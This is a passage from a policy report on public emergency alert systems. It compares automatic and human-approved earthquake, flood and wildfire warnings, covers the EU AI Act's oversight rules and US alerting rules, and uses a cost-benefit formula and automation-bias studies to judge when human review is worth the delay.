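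The department does not wait for a seismologist to check an alert because even a short delay could use up much of the warning time. The department estimates that if the system had existed in 2001, when a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck near Olympia in Washington State, people in Victoria would have had about 20 seconds of warning and people in Vancouver about 30. A ten-second check would have cut Victoria's warning by about half.

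Slow delivery would have the same effect. The national alerting system already carried severe weather alerts, and CRHNet (2024), a presentation on the earthquake system's design, notes that earthquake alerts need much faster delivery than existing uses. Natural Resources Canada does not appear to have published how long its alerts take to reach phones, so it is hard to judge how much of the theoretical warning time people get.

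The first public alert came on 21 February 2025, after an earthquake north of Vancouver. People up to 300 km away reported feeling it, but nobody reported damage or injuries. Some phones outside the target area also sounded, which the department attributes to the complexity of alerting through mobile networks. As at ShakeAlert, the seismologists' work began after the alert had gone out, when they answered hundreds of calls from the press and the public.

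In April 2026, the system detected a magnitude 3.9 earthquake in Quebec and correctly sent no alert, because the magnitude was below both thresholds. The department's account, which runs to that month, describes no false public alerts and only one real one. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. ShakeAlert had sent public alerts for six years before it warned of an earthquake that had not happened.

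ShakeAlert's record is relevant to Canada because, according to PreventionWeb, Canada uses the same software. The two countries' systems exchange information, but according to the design presentation, only Canada's copies of the software can trigger Canadian alerts. A false detection in a US processing centre therefore cannot by itself set off phones in Vancouver. But the Canadian software could produce the same false detection if it received the same faulty data.

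### What registers and gateways can check

CAP gave both countries a common format for areas, severity codes and cancellations. It did not determine who could send an alert or whether anyone had to approve it:

| Decision | India | Canada's earthquake alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start an alert | Five forecasting agencies | Natural Resources Canada's software |
| Who approves each one | A state official, unless time is very short | No one |
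| Who decides whether phones sound | Usually the same official | Magnitude and intensity thresholds set in advance |
| Who reviews performance | NDMA, through a national dashboard | Natural Resources Canada |

Where no person reviews an alert, preventing errors depends more on the list of authorised senders and the gateway's checks. These are good at catching some errors: the list can keep out an impostor, a profile can reject a message with no location, and a gateway can reject an alert for an area outside the sender's territory. SACHET does something similar by sending each proposed alert only to the state it concerns.

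None of these checks would have stopped India's midnight alerts, which came from authorised officials. But a gateway could reduce the harm by limiting how many alerts it passes on. For example, it could hold a sender's fifth thunderstorm alert for the same district in one night while letting a tsunami warning through immediately.

The World Meteorological Organization keeps an international register of alerting authorities. Services that collect CAP alerts from many countries, such as Google's, can use the register to check that a sender is official. ITU (2025), training material for countries adopting CAP, warns that the register is meant for collecting alerts and informing the public, not for real-time delivery, because the services that use it check for new alerts only at intervals.

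### Advice to countries adopting CAP

The United Nations programme Early Warnings for All aims to give everyone access to warnings. About a third of the world's people still lack an effective system, and many countries are adopting CAP as they build one. The WMO's free software for writing CAP alerts had 25 working installations by October 2025, with 13 more planned or in development, according to the *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training*. The WMO promotes the software especially to African weather services.

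The ITU's training divides alerting into seven steps, from the decision to send an alert to feedback on delivery. In this scheme, software can make the first decision, but a separate approval step is meant to ensure that the alert complies with national rules. The training does not require a person to carry out this step. A country could therefore follow the advice by having an official approve every message, as India usually does, or by approving a rule in advance, as Canada does for earthquakes.

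Dixit and colleagues lean towards India's approach. They advise other countries to build a central platform where disaster authorities review and refine alerts, with written procedures for each type of hazard. For earthquakes, tsunamis, landslides and lightning, they recommend cell broadcast for the first alert and text messages for further information. They also suggest regularly reviewing whether alerts go out early enough and whether authorities act on the ones they receive.

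This advice on organisation is sound, but it includes too little about overuse. Their study did not assess how people respond to alerts, and it was published a year before India suspended cell broadcast. A country that copies SACHET's approval step should also decide which alerts can sound a siren, or it may repeat India's experience once it can deliver alerts quickly.

At the workshop, Giorgi Grigolashvili, an emergency management specialist from Georgia, listed unclear policies and weak coordination between agencies among the main obstacles to CAP in developing countries. Free software solves neither problem and may expose both sooner, because an agency can start publishing alerts before anyone has settled who is responsible for approving them.

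Brazil will have to settle this for more than 5,500 municipalities. Its national CAP platform already lets local authorities issue alerts, and Brazil plans to give every municipality access. Local officials may know sooner than a national agency which street is flooding, but some small municipalities may have nobody available at night to give a second approval. Brazil could limit each account to its own territory and, as an FCC official recommended after Hawaii's false alert, require a second approval only for alerts that cover a large population.

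The ITU advises authorities and phone companies to agree on the details of their CAP messages before a system goes live. That is also a good time to agree which alerts can go out without approval.

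## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and US alerting rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but most public warning software probably falls outside that category. US federal rules cover who can send an alert and how broadcasters and phone companies deliver it, but do not specify whether a person or a program decides to send it.

### What Article 14 requires

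Article 14 of the Act contains the oversight rule, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce in full. Whoever develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
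- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a system's output only when it is used for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The Act therefore does not require a second person to approve a mass warning, even a nationwide one.

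These duties apply only if the software counts as an AI system and its use is high-risk.

### Learned models and fixed thresholds

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* reports. A siren that sounds when a river passes three metres is therefore not an AI system, but a model that has learned from past floods when to sound the siren would be one.

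Many warning systems lie between these examples. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* lists traditional physics models among the exclusions, even if machine learning makes them faster. The Act could therefore exclude a program that simulates tsunamis but cover a model trained to predict wave heights directly from seismic recordings, even though both might produce the same warning.

Software whose rules were written by people can also fall under the Act. The guidelines count logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques but exclude "classical heuristic systems", according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*. A program that weighs evidence using hundreds of expert rules might count as AI, while one with a few thresholds would not, but the boundary between them is unclear.

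The EU AI Act covers only AI systems, which is a poor way to sort warning systems by risk. The false warnings in Nevada and Japan appear to have come mainly from conventional software, with faulty inputs in one case and misapplied formulas in the other. The Act might not have applied to either system even if both had been used in the EU.

### Emergency dispatch and critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI, and two of them are closely related to public warning. One covers AI that classifies emergency calls or decides where to send emergency services. The other covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

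Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that predicts when emergency services will be needed falls under the high-risk category for emergency dispatch only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send them. One example outside the category is AI that monitors weather and seismic activity for early signs of disaster. But a wildfire system that triggers the dispatch of crews, or clearly recommends how to allocate them, is high-risk even if staff make the final decision.

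The infrastructure category is also narrow. It covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, and only where a member state has identified the operator as critical. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A flood warning sent over a phone network protects people rather than the network, even if the network is critical infrastructure.

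Applied to some invented European systems, the draft gives roughly these results:

| System | AI system? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Siren triggered by a fixed river level | No | No |
| Earthquake alerts based on formulas and fixed thresholds | Probably not | No |
| Trained model that detects earthquakes and alerts the public | Yes | Probably not |
| Trained model that finds smoke in camera images and notifies a duty officer | Yes | Probably not |
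| The same smoke model, if it also recommends which crews to send | Yes | Yes |
| Trained model that uses water levels to control a lock on a critical road network | Yes | Yes |

The Act would thus regulate a model that helps dispatch one fire engine more strictly than a model that can alert ten million people, even though a whole town can lose the chance to escape if the second model fails to send a warning. The stricter treatment of dispatch has some logic, because a wrong decision can deprive a particular person of help.

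An agency cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect a system's purpose, although it can help show that the software does only preparatory work. One exempt example is AI that interprets flood data so that a commander can decide where to position equipment in advance.

The classification could still change. The Commission can amend the high-risk list, and an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has redefined "safety component" since the draft guidelines appeared. The new definition includes any component of a product or AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. Warning software fits this definition well, but it would still have to be part of the management and operation of critical infrastructure. The final guidelines will not be binding,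 but they could clarify how the new definition and the infrastructure requirement fit together. They are due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### When the duties begin

No warning system has to comply with Article 14 yet. The amending law postponed the rules for uses on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, lawmakers postponed the rules for the listed uses mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show that they comply were late.

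Systems already in use before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

This would give private operators a reason to leave flawed algorithms alone if the EU classed earthquake alerts as high-risk. A company that rebuilt its algorithm after a serious failure, as Google did after the Türkiye earthquake, might then have to meet the full requirements, which it would avoid by leaving the algorithm unchanged.

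### Oversight when nobody has time to act

If the EU added earthquake alerts to the list, a strict reading of Article 14 would make fully automatic alerting unlawful, because nobody could override an alert before it reached phones. However, the article requires such oversight powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A compulsory human check that left people near the epicentre without a warning would defeat that aim. The more flexible reading is therefore more convincing, although courts have not yet ruled on it.

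Under that reading, people would oversee the system between alerts. Staff could watch for faulty sensors and disconnect them, as ShakeAlert's operators did in Nevada, or switch off alerts for a whole country, as Google did in Brazil. After a false alert, they could send a cancellation and correct the software.

Gaube and colleagues describe a further layer, compliance oversight, which is the enforcement of legal and contractual obligations. A hospital compliance officer, for example, might order a model to be retrained based on patient reports. An inspector of warning systems could order an agency to replay its past false alerts after every software update. Such replays might have revealed that Japan's 700 km safeguard had stopped working.

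Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test suits earthquake alerts better than asking whether someone could have stopped a particular message. They also insist that organisations assign oversight to specific people and train them for it. They acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, but do not say what should happen then.

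The stop button is harder to adapt because a warning system that is off will miss the next earthquake, whereas a factory robot is usually safe when it is off. A better safe state would be a restricted mode. For example, until engineers had found the fault, the software could require more stations to detect an earthquake before it issued a warning, or warn only people within 100 km of the epicentre.

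### Testing whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can watch people oversee the system and measure how often they notice and correct errors.

Checklists take little effort, but a system can pass one even if its human oversight does not work. Japan's earthquake warning system would have scored well on a checklist because it had staff who could cancel a warning. A drill using a false magnitude 9.9 reading might have shown how long those staff would take to cancel the warning.

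Experiments are better evidence, but they need many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that staff catch at least 90 per cent of false alerts, testers would need 29 staged false alerts and staff would have to catch every one:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If one in ten staged alerts were false, so that staff did not expect an error each time, the test would need 290 alerts. At five minutes each, that is about 24 hours of work for one team. Langer and colleagues add that the results may not apply elsewhere and that it is unclear whether testers should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

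They suggest combining the methods and running experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. For warning systems, it is sensible to choose the method based on how much time a person has to intervene. Where a person approves each flood alert, the authority should test that person under realistic pressure. Where nobody can intervene in time, it makes more sense to test the software with recorded failures and measure how quickly staff send a correction.

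European and international bodies are still writing the relevant standards. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible.

### Who can send a US alert

In the United States, the president and thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies can send alerts, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). FEMA controls access to IPAWS, and the FCC regulates the broadcasters and phone companies that deliver the messages.

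To get access, a state or local authority needs compatible software, a signed agreement with FEMA and permission for the areas and types of alert it wants to send. Its staff must complete FEMA's online training, and every month it must demonstrate in the closed test laboratory that it can write and send a message. The monthly test gives officials practice, which matters because many of them almost never send a real alert. But it only tests whether they can operate the software, not whether they would recognise when to send an alert and when not to.

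The duty to report false alerts falls mainly on the broadcasters and cable companies that transmit them. Under a rule the FCC adopted in July 2018, after Hawaii's false missile alert, they must inform the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that they have transmitted a false alert. The FCC only encourages FEMA and state and local governments to report one.

This assigns the duty to the wrong party, because the sender usually learns of a mistake first and has the records to explain it. The rule also does not appear to cover a false alert sent only to phones, like ShakeAlert's in December 2025, because it concerns the broadcast Emergency Alert System (EAS).

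### The federal review of alerting

The FCC began a full review of EAS and WEA in August 2025 and received 55 comments and 20 replies. In June 2026 it adopted new cybersecurity requirements for EAS to prevent criminals and foreign adversaries from hijacking broadcasts.

The FCC also settled on three goals for the systems: rapid notification, instructions that help protect life and property, and a way for officials to communicate before, during and after an emergency. USGS objected that these goals describe what a system can do but don't address whether it keeps people safe. Botterell, who wrote the 2006 account of CAP, also stressed results. The FCC kept its goals, saying they already covered such concerns.

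Kerr County had permission to alert every phone in a chosen area but did not use it during the 2025 flood. The system was working if judged by its capabilities. A goal based on results would have required someone to count how many people received a warning in time.

Several further proposals remain open. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) set a 29 September deadline for the last round of comments, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted final rules since.

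One proposal would require phone companies to keep sending an alert until the emergency ends, so that people who enter the danger area later also receive it. In 2021, AT&T told the FCC that it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon repeated them once, a minute after the first transmission. A driver who reached a flooded valley ten minutes after the alert might have received it on AT&T but not on Verizon. The change would help people in real emergencies, but it would prolong false alerts unless every network acted promptly on cancellations.

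The FCC also wants to remove outdated exceptions to its rules on precise targeting. But since 2019 it has let phone companies skip precise targeting for USGS earthquake warnings, presumably because speed matters more. It is now considering how to make those warnings more noticeable, which would also make them more disruptive, whether true or false.

None of the main proposals would set an accuracy standard for automatic detection or require human approval. A law firm's note, *FCC Considers Significant Overhaul of Nation's Alert and Warning Systems* (2025), predicted that the review could affect many previously unregulated parties. But so far the main proposals concern EAS and WEA, not the alerts Google generates itself.

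### What neither approach covers

The EU approach could, in principle, require a developer to show, before anyone relies on a model, that people can understand and correct it. US access rules cannot do this, because an authorised sender can connect a poor detector to IPAWS. But the US rules apply to every message sent through the official channels, whether it comes from a neural network, a fixed threshold or an official.

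A simple automatic trigger can escape meaningful review under both the EU AI Act and US alerting rules. It is not AI under the Act, and the US rules require only an authorised sender. This may be reasonable for a siren on one river, but when a system can alert millions of people, a regulator should at least know how often its trigger is wrong.

Neither the EU AI Act nor the US alerting rules do much about people who fail to warn. Article 14 of the Act protects an overseer's power to stop an output, but in Valencia, by one official's account, senior officials used that power to hold back a warning that people needed. US rules allow an authority to send an alert but don't require it to, and the reporting rule covers false alerts but not missed or late ones. An official worried about blame therefore has more reason to fear sending a false alert than sending a true one too late.

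Extending the reporting duty to senders, and to late alerts as well as false ones, would help correct this without delaying any warning. An authority could report when it first had evidence of the danger, when it sent the alert, and whether a person or a program decided to send it.

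## When a human check is worth the delay

A person who reviews alerts can stop false ones, but also delays true ones and may block some of them by mistake. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often alerts are false, how much harm a false alert does, and how quickly a true alert loses its value. A short formula lets us compare these effects.

### The formula

Suppose software has detected signs of a hazard and has an alert ready to send. Let:

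- p = the chance that the hazard is real
- T = the lead time if the alert goes out immediately
- L(T) = the harm people avoid with that lead time
- C = the cost of a false alert, including injuries, lost time and lost trust
- d = the time a review takes
- q = the share of false alerts the reviewer stops
- r = the share of true alerts the reviewer wrongly blocks

If the alert goes out automatically, its expected value is

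pL(T) − (1 − p)C

With a review, true alerts arrive later and some never arrive, but fewer false ones get through. The expected value becomes

p(1 − r)L(T − d) − (1 − p)(1 − q)C

Review pays when the second value is higher than the first, which simplifies to

(1 − p)qC > p[L(T) − (1 − r)L(T − d)]

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents by stopping false alerts. The right side is the protection people lose because true alerts arrive late or not at all. The formula leaves out the cost of employing reviewers and assumes everyone has the same lead time. Where lead times differ, an authority can apply it to each area separately.

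### Why review cannot help near an epicentre

Close to an earthquake's epicentre, a review takes longer than the lead time. The alert would arrive after the shaking, so L(T − d) is zero and review pays only if

(1 − p)qC > pL(T)

But an automatic alert is worth sending only if pL(T) is greater than (1 − p)C. Because q cannot exceed 1, the two conditions cannot hold at once, so even a perfect reviewer cannot improve on an automatic alert that is worth sending. If the alert is not worth sending, the authority should raise the threshold, because a reviewer could only approve messages that arrive too late.

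This proof does not apply farther away, where people may have half a minute or more. Even there, human review can do little good if nearly all alerts follow real earthquakes. Only three of about 1,300 events that set off Google's alerts were false. At that rate, a reviewer who made no mistakes would be worthwhile only if the harm from delaying a true alert averaged less than about 1/430 of the harm from a false one.

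Alerts for real earthquakes can also be unnecessary, because the shaking in a particular place may be too weak to do damage. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, modelled a system that instantly knows an earthquake's final size and position. They considered a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, and for whom that damage costs 100 times as much as taking cover:

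| User takes cover when predicted shaking reaches | Share of preventable cost avoided | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of gravity | 28 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 6.4 per cent of gravity | 80 per cent | 79 per cent |

The lower threshold is far better for this user, although about four out of five of its alerts are false. A reviewer could not remove those false alerts, because the modelled system already has complete information about the earthquake and the remaining uncertainty is in how the ground will respond. Reviewers can stop only errors they can recognise, such as an alert for an earthquake that never happened.

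### A flash flood with an hour's lead time

Human review can be worth the delay when there is more time. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an hour's warning of a real flood avoids 100 units of harm.

Suppose half of all triggers are real and a false alert costs 10 units. A review takes five minutes, stops 70 per cent of false alerts and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of true ones. With 55 minutes' warning instead of 60, nearly everyone can still reach high ground, so people avoid 99 units of harm. The two sides of the formula are then:

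harm prevented = 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5

protection lost = 0.5 × (100 − 0.98 × 99) = 1.5

Review pays, but changing any one of several assumptions reverses the result:

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Protection lost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Reviewer blocks 10 per cent of true alerts | 3.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Review takes 40 minutes, and 20 minutes' warning avoids only 60 units | 3.5 | 20.6 | No |
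| 90 per cent of triggers are real | 0.7 | 2.7 | No |
| A false alert costs only 3 units | 1.1 | 1.5 | No |

The reviewer's mistakes matter more than the five-minute delay. Even in the original example, wrongly blocked alerts account for two-thirds of the lost protection, and review is no longer worthwhile once the reviewer blocks more than about 6 per cent of true alerts. A sleeping official effectively blocks every alert until someone else takes over.

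### What a false alert costs

Some of the harm from a false alarm comes from people's immediate response. Ynet's *Over 2,000 Israelis injured rushing to shelters* reports that more than 2,000 people were injured on their way to shelter during the war with Iran. In a hospital study of 174 cases, 88 per cent of the injuries happened inside homes and more than a third involved fractures. The missile threat was real, but people can fall on the stairs just as easily during a false alarm.

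These injuries do not necessarily justify waiting for more certainty. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* combined data on injuries during missile attacks with the uncertainties of Israel's earthquake warning system. It found that injuries from urgent alerts would cost much less than injuries from delayed ones.

People also lose time when they shelter unnecessarily. Until October 2007, US tornado warnings covered whole counties. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that smaller warning areas could save 66 million hours of sheltering a year, worth $750 million, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, a false alert that sends 50,000 people to shelter for half an hour costs about $280,000, which is small compared with the value of saving one life.

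Lost trust could do far more harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. Research on tornadoes has produced conflicting evidence on whether this happens. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter, examined US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The data covered casualties but not how people responded to warnings, so they cannot show that people died because they had ignored one.

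In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, how they had responded to it. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet they did not seem to know how often warnings were false. About 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. The researchers urged significant caution about the result, partly because it is hard to explain how false alarms could change people's behaviour without their noticing them.

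In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, contrary to the "cry wolf" theory. However, false alarms made up almost 90 per cent of warnings in the average respondent's county, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning had been false. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if false alarms became rare.

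A single false alert seems to do little lasting damage to trust. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Earthquake Early Warning alert in Israel due to a 370 T explosion* (Schardong, Kurzon and colleagues) reports that the software produced its first estimate about four seconds after the blast, far too soon for a person to intervene. But the army could have told the seismologists about the explosion beforehand, which would not have delayed any real alert.

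*Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon after the alert, including some who had not received it. Most were still motivated to follow earthquake alerts, and respondents tolerated false ones fairly well, though less well than false missile alerts. These are stated attitudes, and people may behave differently when the next alert sounds.

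*From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistaken county-wide alert during the January 2025 Los Angeles fires had little effect on trust in phone alerts. The people most unhappy with the service were those who had to evacuate and received a late alert or none. Missed alerts can therefore damage trust too, so a reviewer who blocks true alerts to protect trust may lower it.

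Repeated alerts are more worrying. In Carnation, Washington, where sirens have repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study responses to more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened over time, and changes in the alerts' accuracy did not explain the decline. If people tire of alerts in general, stopping only the false ones will not keep them responding.

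The harm from a false alert therefore probably depends on how many alerts people have recently received. There is little reason to delay true earthquake alerts for a human check if a system sends one false alert in six years, but an authority that wakes people every week has a much stronger case for reviewing its alerts or sending fewer.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors and sometimes reject correct results. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They first judged for themselves whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and made a final decision. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

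| Viewing time | Accuracy of people with the system | Accuracy of the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6 per cent | 92.3 per cent |
| 5 seconds | 79.3 per cent | 92.3 per cent |
| 10 seconds | 79.8 per cent | 92.3 per cent |

People averaged 65.3 per cent accuracy unaided and did better with the system's help, but still worse than the system alone. These averages imply that participants rejected between 14 and 23 per cent of the system's correct answers. In the flood example, a reviewer who blocked that share of true alerts would do more harm than good, even if the review were instant.

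Seeing the system's wrong answer led some participants to abandon their own correct one. Shorter viewing times did not significantly increase this effect, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

Experts are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. All groups gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists did so 46 per cent of the time and inexperienced ones 20 per cent.

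If those percentages were the shares of false alerts that reviewers stopped in the flood example, review would be worth the delay with the very experienced reviewers but not with the inexperienced ones. Reviewers in that example need to stop more than about 30 per cent of false alerts to justify the delay.

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes may not help much. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of coloured cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of sample. Those warned about AI errors misclassified 32 per cent of these samples, compared with 35 per cent for those not warned and only 4 per cent for people working without the AI.

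None of these experiments involved public warnings, and a forecaster who has watched a storm for an hour knows much more than someone who has seen a face for two seconds. US forecasters in earlier tests tended to trust their own analysis when it conflicted with the software's. But these experiments show that an authority should measure its reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming that human review adds safety.

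A reviewer is most useful when they have evidence that the software lacks. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for effective monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The Los Angeles staff lacked the first, because their screen did not show what the gateway had received, whereas Japan's staff could see that the seismometers were quiet.

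Authorities can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's. Hua and colleagues note that, in earlier research, statistically combining independent human and machine decisions produced better results than either alone. Asking for a separate judgement would suit a flood with an hour's lead time better than a tornado that is already forming.

### The cases compared

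The table lists the main failures described so far. Lead time is the warning time a prompt alert could have given or, for a false event, roughly what it would have given if the event had been real. Accounts of the Nevada correction differ in detail, but FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts the cancellation roughly an hour after the alert.

| Case | Hazard | Lead time | Place of the person | Type of failure | Time to correction |
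|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2025 | Earthquake | Almost none nearby; about a minute in the Bay Area | Outside the loop | False alert from faulty data | About an hour |
| Japan, 2026 | Earthquake | Probably none in Hokkaido; under a minute in Tokyo | On the loop | Exaggerated magnitude | 8 minutes |
| Türkiye, 2023 (Google) | Earthquake | Up to 35 seconds | Outside the loop | Magnitude far too low; few loud alerts | Too late to help |
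| Valencia, 2024 | Flash flood | 22 minutes from the first draft to the deadliest hour | In the loop | Late alert | 93 minutes from draft to alert |
| Kerr County, 2025 | Flash flood | 48 minutes from the request to the river's peak at Hunt | In the loop | Late alert | At least 39 minutes from request to alert |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Missile | Minutes | In the loop | Officer mistook a drill for an attack | 38 minutes |
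| Los Angeles, 2025 | Wildfire | Varied by area | In the loop | Target area lost after approval | 20 minutes |
| Cuba, 2026 | Earthquake | Seconds | Running a network test, by the company's account | False alert | Unclear |
| Washington State, 2026 | Distant tsunami | At least 3.5 hours | In the loop | Staff misread a bulletin | 69 minutes from bulletin to one county's all-clear |

In the earthquake cases, a person had no time to prevent the harm near the source. In the floods, people had time to approve an alert but did not send it promptly, even though the approval or technical check reportedly took less than three minutes. A review planned to take five minutes may therefore take 90 unless the authority sets a deadline.

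The table can't show how often review succeeds, because false alerts that get through make the news, while the public never hears about those a reviewer rejects. The cases show ways that review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate q or r.

### Thresholds and graded alerts

Software can also filter out false alerts, usually with almost no delay. When d is zero, the formula becomes

(1 − p)qC > prL(T)

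With the flood example's figures, a filter is worth using if the share of false alerts it stops is more than ten times the share of true alerts it blocks. A human reviewer is worth adding only if they catch enough of the remaining false alerts to make up for the delay and mistakes they add.

Raising the warning threshold is the simplest filter, but it usually blocks some true alerts too. Lim and colleagues report that the share of tornado warnings that prove false has fallen since 2012, but so have lead times and the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes an expert who said forecasters' skill had not changed, but they were using "a higher threshold for warning".

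Raising the alert threshold sometimes adds very little delay. When Marcou and colleagues replayed the 2023 Türkiye earthquake, alerts with a threshold of intensity 4 arrived at almost the same times as those with a threshold of 3. An agency could use such replays to find a threshold that spares people unnecessary alerts without delaying the important ones.

The best threshold also depends on what people do when they get an alert. Minson and colleagues describe a printer who loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam. Perfect alerts could save this printer at most 80 per cent of the loss. A nuclear plant may not benefit at all, because an emergency shutdown can cost more than $250 million. A person who takes cover loses only a few seconds, so the public can accept a much lower threshold than the printer or the plant.

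Graded alerts apply this principle to different levels of danger. An authority can send a quiet notice when the evidence is weak and a loud alarm when it is strong, which reduces the harm from a mistake without delaying the first message. In a flood, software could immediately notify campsites beside the river while an official decides whether to sound the alarm across the whole valley.

Alerts can similarly be graded by area. Israel issues earthquake alerts starting at magnitude 4.5 and can limit them to the areas at risk, using a map of roughly 1,800 zones. The Media Line's *Earthquake Alerts To Begin at 4.5 Magnitude, Israel’s Home Front Command Says* adds that the alert begins with a spoken warning so people can distinguish it from a missile siren.

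Software can assign the wrong grade, as Google's did in Türkiye in 2023. A graded system should therefore upgrade alerts quickly when new data arrive, and use the louder alert at night if the estimate is still uncertain.

### Replaying past failures

Replay tests, like those ShakeAlert's engineers run before an update, let people review an automated system without delaying a warning. Engineers can spend a week studying an error that a duty officer would have had only seconds to notice during a live event.

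The test set should include both false alerts and real disasters. Software that stops every past false alert may also miss real disasters, and engineers can only find this out by testing it on recordings of real events. For each recording, they can compare whether the old and new versions send an alert, when they send it, and how large an area it covers. They can then refuse to release an update that brings back an old false alert or delays a true one by more than an agreed limit.

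The recordings need to preserve the data exactly as the software received them, including any gaps and delays. The communications fault that helped cause the false alert in the Nevada event would not appear in the clean record of ground motion that seismologists often want.

Replays cover only failures that have already happened. Engineers can extend them by adding artificial faults, such as a frozen sensor, to real recordings. They should also set aside some recordings to test the finished software, because a program adjusted to fit one earthquake may perform worse in the next.

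### Cancellation and review afterwards

Monitoring with fast cancellation leaves true alerts at full speed. It helps when much of the harm from a false alert comes later. Let S be the part of that harm a cancellation can still prevent, and K the harm done by cancelling a true alert. If q and r now refer to cancellations, monitoring pays when

(1 − p)qS > prK

S can be large for a false evacuation because people may stay on crowded roads for an hour or more. After a false earthquake alert, people take cover within seconds, so a cancellation mainly limits confusion and tells them they can get up. K can be very large in both cases, so staff need clear evidence before they cancel an alert.

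Cancellations also depend on timely delivery. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) found many reports of late and missed alerts in public surveys and concluded that delivery delays are substantial and highly variable. A cancellation sent over the same channels could be delayed similarly, so a duty officer who sends one within a minute cannot assume that everyone will have received it a minute later.

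Surveys like these can also improve the next decision, because they measure how much lead time people had rather than when an agency published its alert. To estimate p, q and r, authorities could combine the surveys with a record of every alert a reviewer approved, changed or blocked, and later check whether each hazard was real.

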